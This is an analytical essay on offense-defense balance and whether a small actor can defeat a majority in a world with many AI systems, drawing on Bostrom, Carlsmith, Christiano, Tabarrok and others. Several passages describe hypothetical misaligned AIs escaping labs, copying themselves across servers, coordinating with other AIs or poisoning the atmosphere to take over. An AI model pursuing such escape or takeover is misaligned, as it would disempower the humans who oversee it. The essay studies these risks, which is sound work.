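# Offense-Defense Balance and Whether a Small Actor Can Win in a Multipolar AI World

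## What it means for a small actor to win against many

A multipolar AI world is one in which several AI systems, or groups equipped with them, hold substantial power and none can dictate to the rest. Some people expect such a world to be safer than one with a single dominant AI, because a system that went rogue would have to face all the others. The idea goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. The Drive's *Tesla Founder Backs an Anti Artificial Intelligence Movement* quotes Sam Altman, one of the founders, comparing AI to human society, where most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and predicting that many AIs "will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, reproduces an account in which the founders settled on many competing systems that would check and balance one another. Elon Musk concluded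 at the time that they should "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

This reassurance rests on two claims. The first is that most of the power will sit with people and systems that want to stop a destructive actor. The second is that whoever holds most of the power can stop those who hold little. The second claim can fail even when the imbalance is large. For example, arsonists still burn buildings even though a police force outnumbers any one of them by thousands to one.

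*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a world with a single superintelligent AI that has a 10 percent chance of being aligned (pursuing the goals people intended) with a world of many such systems, 10 percent of which are aligned. It argues that the world of many is better because humanity would be certain to have some powerful advocates, and it suggests that humanity may survive so long as a "critical mass" of the systems are aligned. The size of that critical mass depends on what a hostile system can do by itself. Suppose that any one system could do irreparable damage, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of behaving well. The world then has a 90 percent chance of escaping harm with one system, but only about a 35 percent chance with ten. Adding more well-behaved systems helps only if they can stop a bad one.

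### Who counts as small

A small actor is an AI system, a human group or a weak state with a small share of the world's resources and capabilities. The majority is the people, states and AI systems that hold most of the power and want to stop a destructive small actor.

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could copy itself to any computer it managed to rent or steal, and no disease could infect it. It would still need electricity and working hardware, which people currently supply. A human group that uses AI must keep its members alive and, for some weapons, hide the place where it works. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, a biological weapon requires a wet laboratory, and a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A weak state has more resources than a misaligned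 AI or a human group, including an army and a territory, but its enemies know where it is.

That last difference affects how each can use a weapon. According to Pimpale, states can usually reveal a weapon and win concessions just by threatening to use it. A group without a state generally has to keep its weapon secret, because others would neutralize the weapon if they knew about it, so the group gains nothing until it uses the weapon. Threats of retaliation may also fail because, as Pimpale points out, terrorists and some dictators may not care about their own lives or those of their compatriots.

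An actor counts as small here if it is small when it moves against the majority. An AI that quietly improved itself until it was more powerful than everyone else would win as a large actor, which is a different problem. Pimpale thinks such a runaway lead is less likely with systems built like today's language models, which would take months or years, rather than hours or weeks, to become strongly superhuman. Several projects could then advance together without any gaining a massive lead.

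### Harm, ruin and takeover

Much confusion on this subject comes from using "win" for different outcomes. An attack may do serious harm, killing many people or wrecking expensive systems, but leave a majority that recovers and hunts down the attacker. It may also do decisive harm, after which the majority can no longer recover or resist, whether or not the attacker gains from it. An attacker who dies in the same plague as the victims has done decisive harm but has not won in the usual sense. Takeover requires much more, because it means lasting control of the world by one actor or coalition against the will of everyone else. The attacker has to survive, disarm the survivors and keep ruling them.

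The standard term for the ability to win against many actors is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Pimpale, Bostrom meant the ability to create a singleton, a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency, and use it to dictate the future. More simply, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its attempt to take over would succeed.

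Pimpale argues for a stricter test, in which an actor must be willing to act as well as able to. In the late 1940s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some American hawks urged a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Pimpale thinks an option that an actor would never use hardly counts as an advantage, so the same weapon may be decisive for one actor and worthless to another. Pimpale's example is a disease that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might accept that many deaths, but a democratic government could not. Bostrom treats ability and willingness separately, which seems better for AI systems because their intentions are harder to establish than their abilities.

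The other half of Pimpale's test is useful however one settles the question of will. It requires an actor with a decisive advantage to be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A group that destroyed civilization and itself would fail this test because it would stop everyone else's development but also end its own.

### The offense-defense balance

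Whether a small actor can reach any of these outcomes depends partly on how much it must invest to overcome the majority's defenses. Scholars of war use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much an attacker must invest, relative to a defender, to reach a given objective. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central to the field in a 1978 article. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranks that article among the most influential of its time on international relations. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend its own.

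Later writers expressed "easier" as a ratio. In a 1995 example quoted in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Sean Lynn-Jones put the balance at 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense. In 1998, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined the ratio as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Lynn-Jones's definition implies that if $3 million is just enough against $1 million, then $6 million is just enough against $2 million, whereas Glaser and Kaufmann's allows the ratio to change as the defender spends more.

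A contest is offense-dominant when an attacker can succeed with much less investment than the defender makes. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) imagines measuring this balance with a yearly exercise at a US Army training center. The defending commander gets a fixed budget for weapons and troops, and the attacking commander's budget is raised until the attackers win, say, 90 percent of the time. Lynn-Jones doubts that anyone can measure the balance directly, and critics of the theory consider the concept too unclear to use. Lynn-Jones also describes the balance as the ease with which resources turn into threat, which is a useful definition for small actors. They have few resources by definition, so their chance of winning depends almost entirely on how easily they can turn those resources into threat.

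According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, an offense-defense balance is relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so no single balance covers a whole technology or era. In a hypothetical example, two cities each spend $100 million on protection. City A spends mostly on police, and City B mostly on clean air and early disease detection. An armed group considers what it could do to each city with a pathogen or with an occupying force.

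| The group's objective | City's investment | Group's minimum investment | Balance (attacker : defender) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devastate City A | $100 million | $1 million | 1:100 |
| Devastate City B | $100 million | $50 million | 1:2 |
| Govern City A | $100 million | $300 million | 3:1 |

A group with $5 million could devastate City A with one release of the pathogen, but it could not devastate City B. It also could not govern City A, which would take people to patrol the streets, keep food coming in and hold off a rescue from outside for years.

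Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula makes the same dependence explicit. They write the success an attacker can expect, E[S], as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. For a chosen level of success S\*, the balance is then

D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*).

The formula puts the defender's investment in the numerator so that a larger number means an easier attack. For City A, it gives 100 for devastation and one third for government. The balance depends on what S measures, so measuring deaths will give a different result from measuring years in power. Unlike the simple ratios, the formula also allows for partial or uncertain success.

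The group's $5 million budget is separate from the offense-defense balance, and Fearon warns against confusing the two. The offense-defense balance determines how much it costs to succeed, while the balance of power describes how much each side has available to spend. A small actor can win only if success costs little enough to make up for its smaller resources. An attacker with a thousandth of what the defender has invested needs an offense-defense balance of 1:1,000 or better.

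Fearon's warning also applies to new inventions. He argues that an innovation only one side has mastered shifts the balance of power, and that whether it favors offense depends on what happens when both sides use it as well as they can. Many historians credit tanks with giving offense the advantage in the 1930s, but at that time Germany had worked out how to use them and others had not. This distinction matters for the reassurance about many AIs. If a rogue system's edge came from a trick the others had not yet learned, they could learn it and the edge would disappear. But if the technology favored attackers even when everyone had mastered it, giving it to everyone would not restore safety.

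Nuclear weapons show that the offense-defense balance can depend on who the opponents are. Fearon counts them as favoring defense between states, provided each side keeps an arsenal that can survive a first strike and retaliate, because attacking then becomes suicidal. That protection relies on fear of retaliation, so the arsenal protects much less against an attacker with no territory to strike or no interest in surviving.

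### Acting alone, together or at the same time

Several AI systems might also bring about a takeover that none could manage alone. Joe Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes three cases in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. An AI agent has a unilateral decisive strategic advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they are able to work together and would succeed in taking over by doing so. In the third case, correlation, many agents seek power in harmful ways during the same period without needing to cooperate, and the combined effect is that humans are disempowered.

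For instance, one AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across server farms in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. The two could even be fighting each other. A war, a natural disaster or the sight of one AI rebelling might prompt many such attempts at once. Six months between attempts would give people a better chance to regain control than a few days would. Carlsmith therefore thinks that advantages that depend on a short burst of power-seeking are harder to avoid than those that would develop over a long period.

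Carlsmith treats copies of an AI as one agent if they share a lineage and work toward the same outcome in the world. A million copies of one model could therefore be a single actor, and a world full of them would be less multipolar than it looked. AIs from different companies count as separate agents even if their goals are similar.

The opening reassurance covers only the unilateral case, so a world that is safe from every single AI can still be in danger from its AIs as a group. Carlsmith suspects that relying on this reassurance may bring about the coordination case, because if only other powerful agents hold a powerful agent back, all of them together may be strong enough to overthrow everyone else. Carlsmith does not think this is inevitable. Humans, tools that are not agents and technology that favors defense could do part of the guarding, and the agents might lack private channels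 to conspire through.

Whether a small actor can win against many is mainly a question about unilateral advantage, extended from AI agents to human groups and weak states. Carlsmith's rough definition of a decisive advantage is the ability to kill or disempower all humans. This needs adjusting for human groups, because killing everyone might amount to taking over for an AI that could keep its own machines running afterward, but a human group that did so would die too. Carlsmith also notes that success comes in degrees, so successive AI systems may have better and better odds without any clear moment at which one acquires the advantage. Carlsmith proposes keeping the rest of the world "sufficiently empowered" relative to any one AI, and how much power is sufficient depends on the offense-defense balance.

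People hold three main views of that balance. The first is that a well-armed majority can keep any small actor in check, because it can use the same technologies and has far more resources. The second, which Bostrom developed as the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that a single sufficiently destructive technology would let a few people or systems ruin civilization, however outnumbered they were. The third, and most alarming, is that a small rogue AI could end up in charge, either by surviving the destruction it caused or by threatening to cause it.

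## The view that a well-armed majority keeps any small actor in check

The best argument for this view is that the majority can keep its share of power by copying whatever the small actor does, without having to outwit it. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, the world has 100 equal competitors, and the AI should end up with about 1 percent of the influence over the future. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, a fellow AI alignment researcher.

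### Copying the small actor

Taylor's original post, *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, proves the result for a simplified contest in which players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, and a rule turns the actions into shares. The rule is symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Taylor shows that if a coalition has at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, and knows how its rivals choose their actions, it can expect at least k/(k + 1) of the total.

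The proof uses symmetry. If there are m rivals and the coalition has at least k times as many players, the coalition can form k teams of m, and each team can choose its actions the way the rivals do. Each team then expects the same share as the rivals. With k + 1 such groups, the rivals can expect at most 1/(k + 1) of the total, and the coalition can expect the rest. If k = 99, the coalition's expected share is at least 99 percent.

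The share a coalition can guarantee itself changes in steps as its size changes. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can form only one full team to match a rival with 40 percent, so it can be sure of only half the total. But a majority can also get much more than its proportional share. Taylor describes a contest in which the whole total goes to whoever picked the most popular action. A majority can choose one of many possible actions at random and have all its members take it, so outsiders don't know which action to pick. This works only if the majority can keep its choice secret, and Taylor notes that it may be easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. Copying is less vulnerable to spying, because no team has to share a secret among more players than its rivals do.

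Taylor's model assumes that players compete for a fixed total, whatever they do. This is its main weakness when applied to small actors with destructive weapons, because a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave less for everyone.

In the real world, the argument depends on what Christiano called the "strategy-stealing assumption". Under this assumption, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

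The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If a misaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the money in a different bank account. Some strategies, such as working mainly with people who share one's values, favor the majority because they depend on numbers. Christiano expects the assumption to fail most seriously if people can build smart AIs but can't align them, because building a smarter AI would then be a good strategy only for the AIs. It could also fail if the AI saves more than humans do. If the AI invests everything it has and humans invest only a tenth, the AI's share could grow from 1 percent to about 10 percent. Christiano thinks a majority could win some of that back, for instance by taxing savers.

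Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, including threats, human fragility and recklessness, and concludes that it isn't strictly true but is a close enough approximation to work with. That seems fair for a contest over money or territory, but the assumption is much less helpful against a weapon of mass destruction. If one of 100 groups with equal resources releases a plague, the other 99 gain nothing by releasing plagues of their own.

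A majority can also stop the minority from doing something bad, which Christiano thinks is what a large human coalition would do in practice. A government, for example, arrests a counterfeiter rather than printing fake money too. This is a stronger reason for confidence than the symmetry argument, but no theorem supports it. Whether the majority can stop an attack depends on how soon it notices and how hard the attack is to block, so the offense-defense balance still matters.

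### Many AIs or one

Christiano's example also begins with humans holding 99 percent of the resources. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that humans would probably keep their 99 percent if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. Shah was more worried that people would deploy AIs without having solved alignment, in which case misaligned AIs would probably come to hold most of the resources.

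*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that many AIs would be safer than one because humanity would have some powerful advocates even if only a tenth of the AIs were aligned. It adds that humans might keep some influence even if most of the AIs were misaligned, as small states gain influence by joining alliances. A misaligned AI that wanted protection from a stronger rival might want humans and their aligned AIs as partners.

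Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow one main exception. If the AIs fought one another for a long time without a winner, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even though many of the AIs were aligned. Someone who expected such conflict to be common might reasonably prefer to gamble once on a single AI. They tentatively judge that having many AIs is still the better bet.

The exception also applies to short conflicts, even one that lasts an afternoon, if a single attack can do decisive harm. The same paper's model of timing gives an advantage to whichever AI is ready to attack first. The aligned tenth would then have to block every serious attack by the other nine tenths, not just speak up for humanity or be a good ally.

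Yann LeCun is more confident that the good side would prevail. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told TIME that smarter, good AIs would take down any badly behaved ones, "the same way we have police or armies." He argued that if developers publish their systems as widely as possible, progress will be as fast as possible and bad actors will always trail behind.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI systems. LeCun replied that many people already have very powerful weapons, since Americans can buy guns almost anywhere. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

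The gun comparison supports only part of LeCun's case. American police can defeat any lone gunman, and no gunman has taken over the country, but gunmen still kill people before the police arrive. Society survives because one person with a rifle can kill only a limited number of people. LeCun's good AIs could also defeat every attacker but respond too late to prevent harm, and how much that matters depends on how much damage an attacker can do first. Staying ahead of attackers isn't enough on its own, because an attacker who is behind needs a weapon that works, and it may not have to be the best one available.

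### A stake in the law

A majority able to stop predators will keep them in check only if it also wants to. Several writers argue that most AIs would want to, because they would profit from a world in which property is safe. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares planning for a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbors who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots and people keep the peace under a law both accept, people needn't care much what the robots want.

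Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, builds on this idea by proposing that people give AIs legal freedoms. Barnett argues that some AIs will probably have their own goals and look for ways to escape control, and that legal freedoms would let them pursue those goals openly, with less reason to deceive anyone. An AI that can earn what it wants would also have something to lose from a war, which would use up resources and might end in defeat. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that under today's law humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, even though the fight would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as corporations do.

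Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), uses Alaska to explain why AIs might protect people who had become useless to them. Alaska holds about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs with property would have the same reason to leave humans alone. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips might do better by working and buying them than by starting a revolution it could lose.

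Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Similarly, they argue, AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything humans own, and they might be able to inspect one another's minds to check that they wouldn't go on to steal from each other. Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to read one another this well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. But Assadi accepts that the reasoning Yudkowsky and Soares reject works only if many AIs develop gradually and can't coordinate perfectly.

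That dispute is mostly about AIs acting as a group. The property argument is stronger against a lone rogue, because one that steals from humans may steal from AIs next, so every AI with savings has a reason to help stop it. But AIs would have less reason to guard against an engineered plague, which can't infect them, than against theft, at least once they no longer needed people to run the power stations. Assadi also concedes that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had, such as those of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. Property rights might greatly reduce the number of attackers, but the majority would still have to stop the rest by force.

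### Six centuries of war and fifty years of computing

If new technology often let small groups overwhelm large ones, history should contain examples. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, looked for them in three fields and found that the balance had stayed remarkably stable.

| Field | Change in technology | Change in attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s | Viruses and ransomware persist, but losses haven't grown to threaten a large share of the internet economy |
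| War | Armies moved from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes | Deaths in war per person show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013 |
| Biology | The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold | Biological attacks are no more frequent or damaging in any noticeable way |

Terrorists now carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had produced by the 1970s, and this hasn't caused the disaster that someone at the time might have predicted. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different bears the burden of proof.

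His tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also makes it harder for attackers to defend, so the balance of power may hardly change.

Readers raised good objections in the comments. Ben Stewart pointed out that historians have long described technologies that changed the balance, such as castles, the cannons that defeated them, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War. Death rates also depend on many other things, so they could stay level while the balance shifted back and forth. Stewart was more worried about non-state groups, which can use a cheap weapon such as a homemade bomb to force a much richer opponent into costly defenses. Another commenter observed that the number of people a lone killer could shoot in a given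 time has risen enormously, regardless of how the balance between armies changed.

The computing evidence is better, since it covers small attackers as well as states, but the public knows little about governments' secret cyber operations. Defenders also had to pay for the stability. According to Tabarrok, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy but roughly in line with the growth of economic activity online. The biological evidence is the weakest of the three because sequencing only reads DNA, and an attacker also has to make a pathogen and spread it.

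Tabarrok's explanation also suggests that the pattern should break when attackers have nothing to defend. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, noted that a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't defending anything. David Manheim concluded that if attackers' need to defend themselves kept the past stable, people should worry more about biological weapons.

Tabarrok's second, later explanation is that defenders spend more as they have more to lose. Long-range rifles made it far easier to kill a president, but presidents don't die at a correspondingly higher rate, because the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. Likewise, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective defense that cost less than the ships. The damage a new weapon could do is therefore an upper limit on what it costs the defender,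 and the actual cost is usually lower. Tabarrok compares predictions of disaster to the fear of running out of oil, which didn't account for the substitutes that high prices would encourage people to find.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which attackers improve and defenders stand still, but it holds only if an affordable defense exists and the defender buys it in time. Presidents got much of their protection after assassins had killed earlier presidents, and the country was still there to pay for it. If the first successful attack does decisive harm, nobody is left to learn from it. The upper limit is also no reassurance when civilization is at risk.

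### Attackers who don't need a habitable world

O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees with Tabarrok that the subject deserves more careful study but finds the war record much less reassuring, partly because deaths don't measure the balance. In theory, wars should be more frequent when offense has the advantage but longer when defense does, and long wars can be very deadly, as the First World War was. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1 percent.

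O'Keefe also argues that a stable average is little help to the losers. Over the centuries, conquerors lose their advantages and have to defend themselves, but the people they wiped out don't come back. A misaligned AI would need an advantage only long enough to seize power permanently. O'Keefe is right that a temporary lead is dangerous, but the historical examples are of powerful states conquering weaker ones. They show that a gap in strength can be fatal to the weaker side, and a small actor facing a majority would be the weaker side.

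The worst wars have become deadlier as well. By O'Keefe's reading of the same graph, conflicts that killed more than 0.1 percent of the world's population were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterward. A reader offered another explanation, which O'Keefe accepted as a good point, that wars used to be local. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population of the United Kingdom but added little to the world total, whereas the two world wars involved much of the planet. The worst conflicts on the graph killed only slightly more than 1 percent of humanity, so the trend alone is no reason to expect a war that kills everyone.

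O'Keefe's most important objection is that an AI may not need the air, food and narrow range of temperatures that humans depend on. O'Keefe imagines an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People would have to build sealed shelters at enormous expense, and most would probably die anyway, while an AI that no longer needed human labor would be in little danger from its own weapon. Tabarrok's rule that attackers must also defend would no longer apply.

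One of O'Keefe's readers went further, arguing that we can learn very little here from wars between humans because the victors nearly always hoped to live on the land afterward. The reader thought that what humans have done to rainforests, buffalo and rats might be a better guide. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made a related point in reply to Tabarrok. For a modest share of national income, states could build bombs far larger than any in today's arsenals, or "salted" bombs designed to spread lasting radioactive fallout. In Gwern's view, they haven't because no sane government has a use for them. Fewer than about ten states have ever been able to consider building them, so the lack of such weapons is weak evidence about whether somebody who wanted them could build them.

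The war record therefore reflects what attackers wanted as well as what they could do. It is reasonable evidence about attackers who mean to rule afterward, because they have to hold what they take and live with the damage, much as past conquerors did. A human group that seizes power needs farms and cities, and so does an AI that still relies on people for electricity and spare parts. The record is poor evidence about attackers who don't mind dying, or about an AI that could keep its own machines running on a ruined planet. Very few attackers willing to die have had weapons that could threaten a whole society, and no such AI has yet existed. Both have lacked the opportunity to defeat the majority, so their not having done so doesn't show that the majority's defenses would hold.

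In the reader's view, the weapons to make the planet unfit for civilization already exist, and the main defense has been to persuade people not to use them. O'Keefe agreed that the calculation changes dramatically if an AI doesn't need the earth to stay habitable, but thinks the offense-defense balance is still relevant. O'Keefe replied that people would still have to ask when they could defend the command and control of nuclear weapons against an AI to judge how much to worry about it using them to cause human extinction.

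## The view that one sufficiently destructive technology is enough

If a weapon is cheap and one use of it does enough damage, the rest of the world gains little protection from outspending its owner. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gave this worry its standard form by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck rather than care.

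### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the physicists it put out of work would have guessed the reason, and others abroad would have made the same discovery. Police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but they could not have found them all. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people lose many cities, abandon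 the rest, and live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

This could not happen with real nuclear weapons, but nobody knew that before doing the research. How hard a weapon is to make depends on nature, and people may learn the answer only when it is too late to keep it secret.

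### The hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition." He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

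Bostrom set this threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. It is also below decisive harm, since the surviving 85 percent might recover. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no small actor could permanently defeat the majority.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

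- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Even well-run countries have murders.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

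His main remedies are much stronger policing and global governance.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. Type-1, which matters most for small actors, is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that actors in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to cause devastation. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause devastation, for example if the side that launched its nuclear weapons first would survive. In Type-2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology with a hidden risk devastates civilization by accident.

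A technology can be fairly hard to use and still be Type-1 if a single use does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, he would expect civilization to collapse within a few years. At least two groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, might have tried. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

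A technology can also be Type-1 if each attack does limited damage but attacks are easy. Hundreds of people who had never met could each destroy a city with a hydrogen bomb, though one person could hardly smuggle bombs into hundreds of cities. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

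### Why a fixed threshold defeats relative power

A balance of power depends on each side's resources relative to the other's. Suppose an attacker must spend at least 1 percent as much as the defender to succeed. A defender that spends $1 billion is then safe from anyone with less than $10 million, and if the defender doubles its spending, the attacker must double its own.

Now suppose that an attack costs $1 million, whatever the defender spends. A group with $1 million has a thousandth of the resources of a $1 billion defender and a hundred-millionth of those of a $100 trillion world economy. Its share is 100,000 times smaller in the second case, but it can carry out the attack in both cases with the same chance of success.

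Economic growth can make this worse. If everyone becomes ten times richer, the majority still has 99 percent of the wealth, but everyone who used to have $100,000 can now afford the attack.

However, few thresholds are completely fixed. In the earlier example of two cities, the one that invested in clean air and early disease detection was 50 times as expensive to devastate. Spending helps the majority if it raises the attacker's minimum cost. An aircraft carrier adds to the majority's share of world power, but it doesn't make a plague more expensive.

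### The arithmetic of many actors

If a fixed minimum is enough, the number of actors who can reach it matters more than their combined strength. Suppose that n actors have such a weapon, and that each has a probability p of trying to use it and succeeding in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

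With 10,000 actors and a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, the risk is about 9.5 percent a year.

| Actors able to attack | Each actor's yearly probability | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

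The formula does not include the actors' share of world power, so the risk would be the same even if the 10,000 together owned only a millionth of the world's wealth.

The danger can also come from well-meaning people. Bostrom points out that if enough of them can each decide whether to publish a weapon design, one will probably misjudge the risk and publish it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about biological weapons in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as AI makes one widely possible. But "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions or more.

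### What deterrence and policing can change

The probability p is the chance that an actor attempts an attack in a given year multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If 1 actor in 1,000 tries each year and 1 attempt in 100 works, p is 1 in 100,000. Deterrence makes attempts less likely, but only among actors who fear punishment. Suppose that this fear stops 9,990 of the 10,000 actors from ever attacking, and that each of the other ten has a 1 percent chance of attacking successfully in any year. The average probability is still 1 in 100,000, and the yearly risk of at least one successful attack is about 9.6 percent. Harsher penalties would not lower that risk if those ten did not care about them.

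Policing lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. If the police stopped 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk would fall from 9.5 percent to 1 percent, but the risk over a decade would still be 9.5 percent. To keep the risk over a century below 10 percent, they would have to stop 99 percent. Controls on materials, equipment or AI models instead reduce n, as does any defense that puts the attack beyond some actors' means.

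Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization, which Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, may do little to reduce Type-1 risk. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The estimate concerns people who will attack if they can, and nobody knows how many of them a new technology would require to cause devastation. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million, but only 12 if each could kill 100 million. Cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number required is between those two figures. If that number could plausibly fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, a factor of two covers only 5 to 10 percent of the range on a logarithmic scale.

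The formula also assumes that actors behave independently, which copies of an AI might not. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model share a hidden flaw, so that either all of them attack or none does. The chance of any attack in a given year falls from 9.5 percent to 1 in 100,000, but all 10,000 copies would attack at once. This lowers the risk of ruin if a single attack could ruin civilization, and raises it if civilization could survive a few attacks but not hundreds, because independent actors would almost never produce hundreds in one year.

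People may also imitate one another. Bostrom expects that after one person had destroyed a city, the idea would occur to everyone, so p would rise after the first attack.

### How long such a civilization might last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. If E is the number of people, groups or states with the means, and P is the yearly probability that each of them uses it, the chance of surviving y years is

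C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. For 10,000 actors with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, that is seven years.

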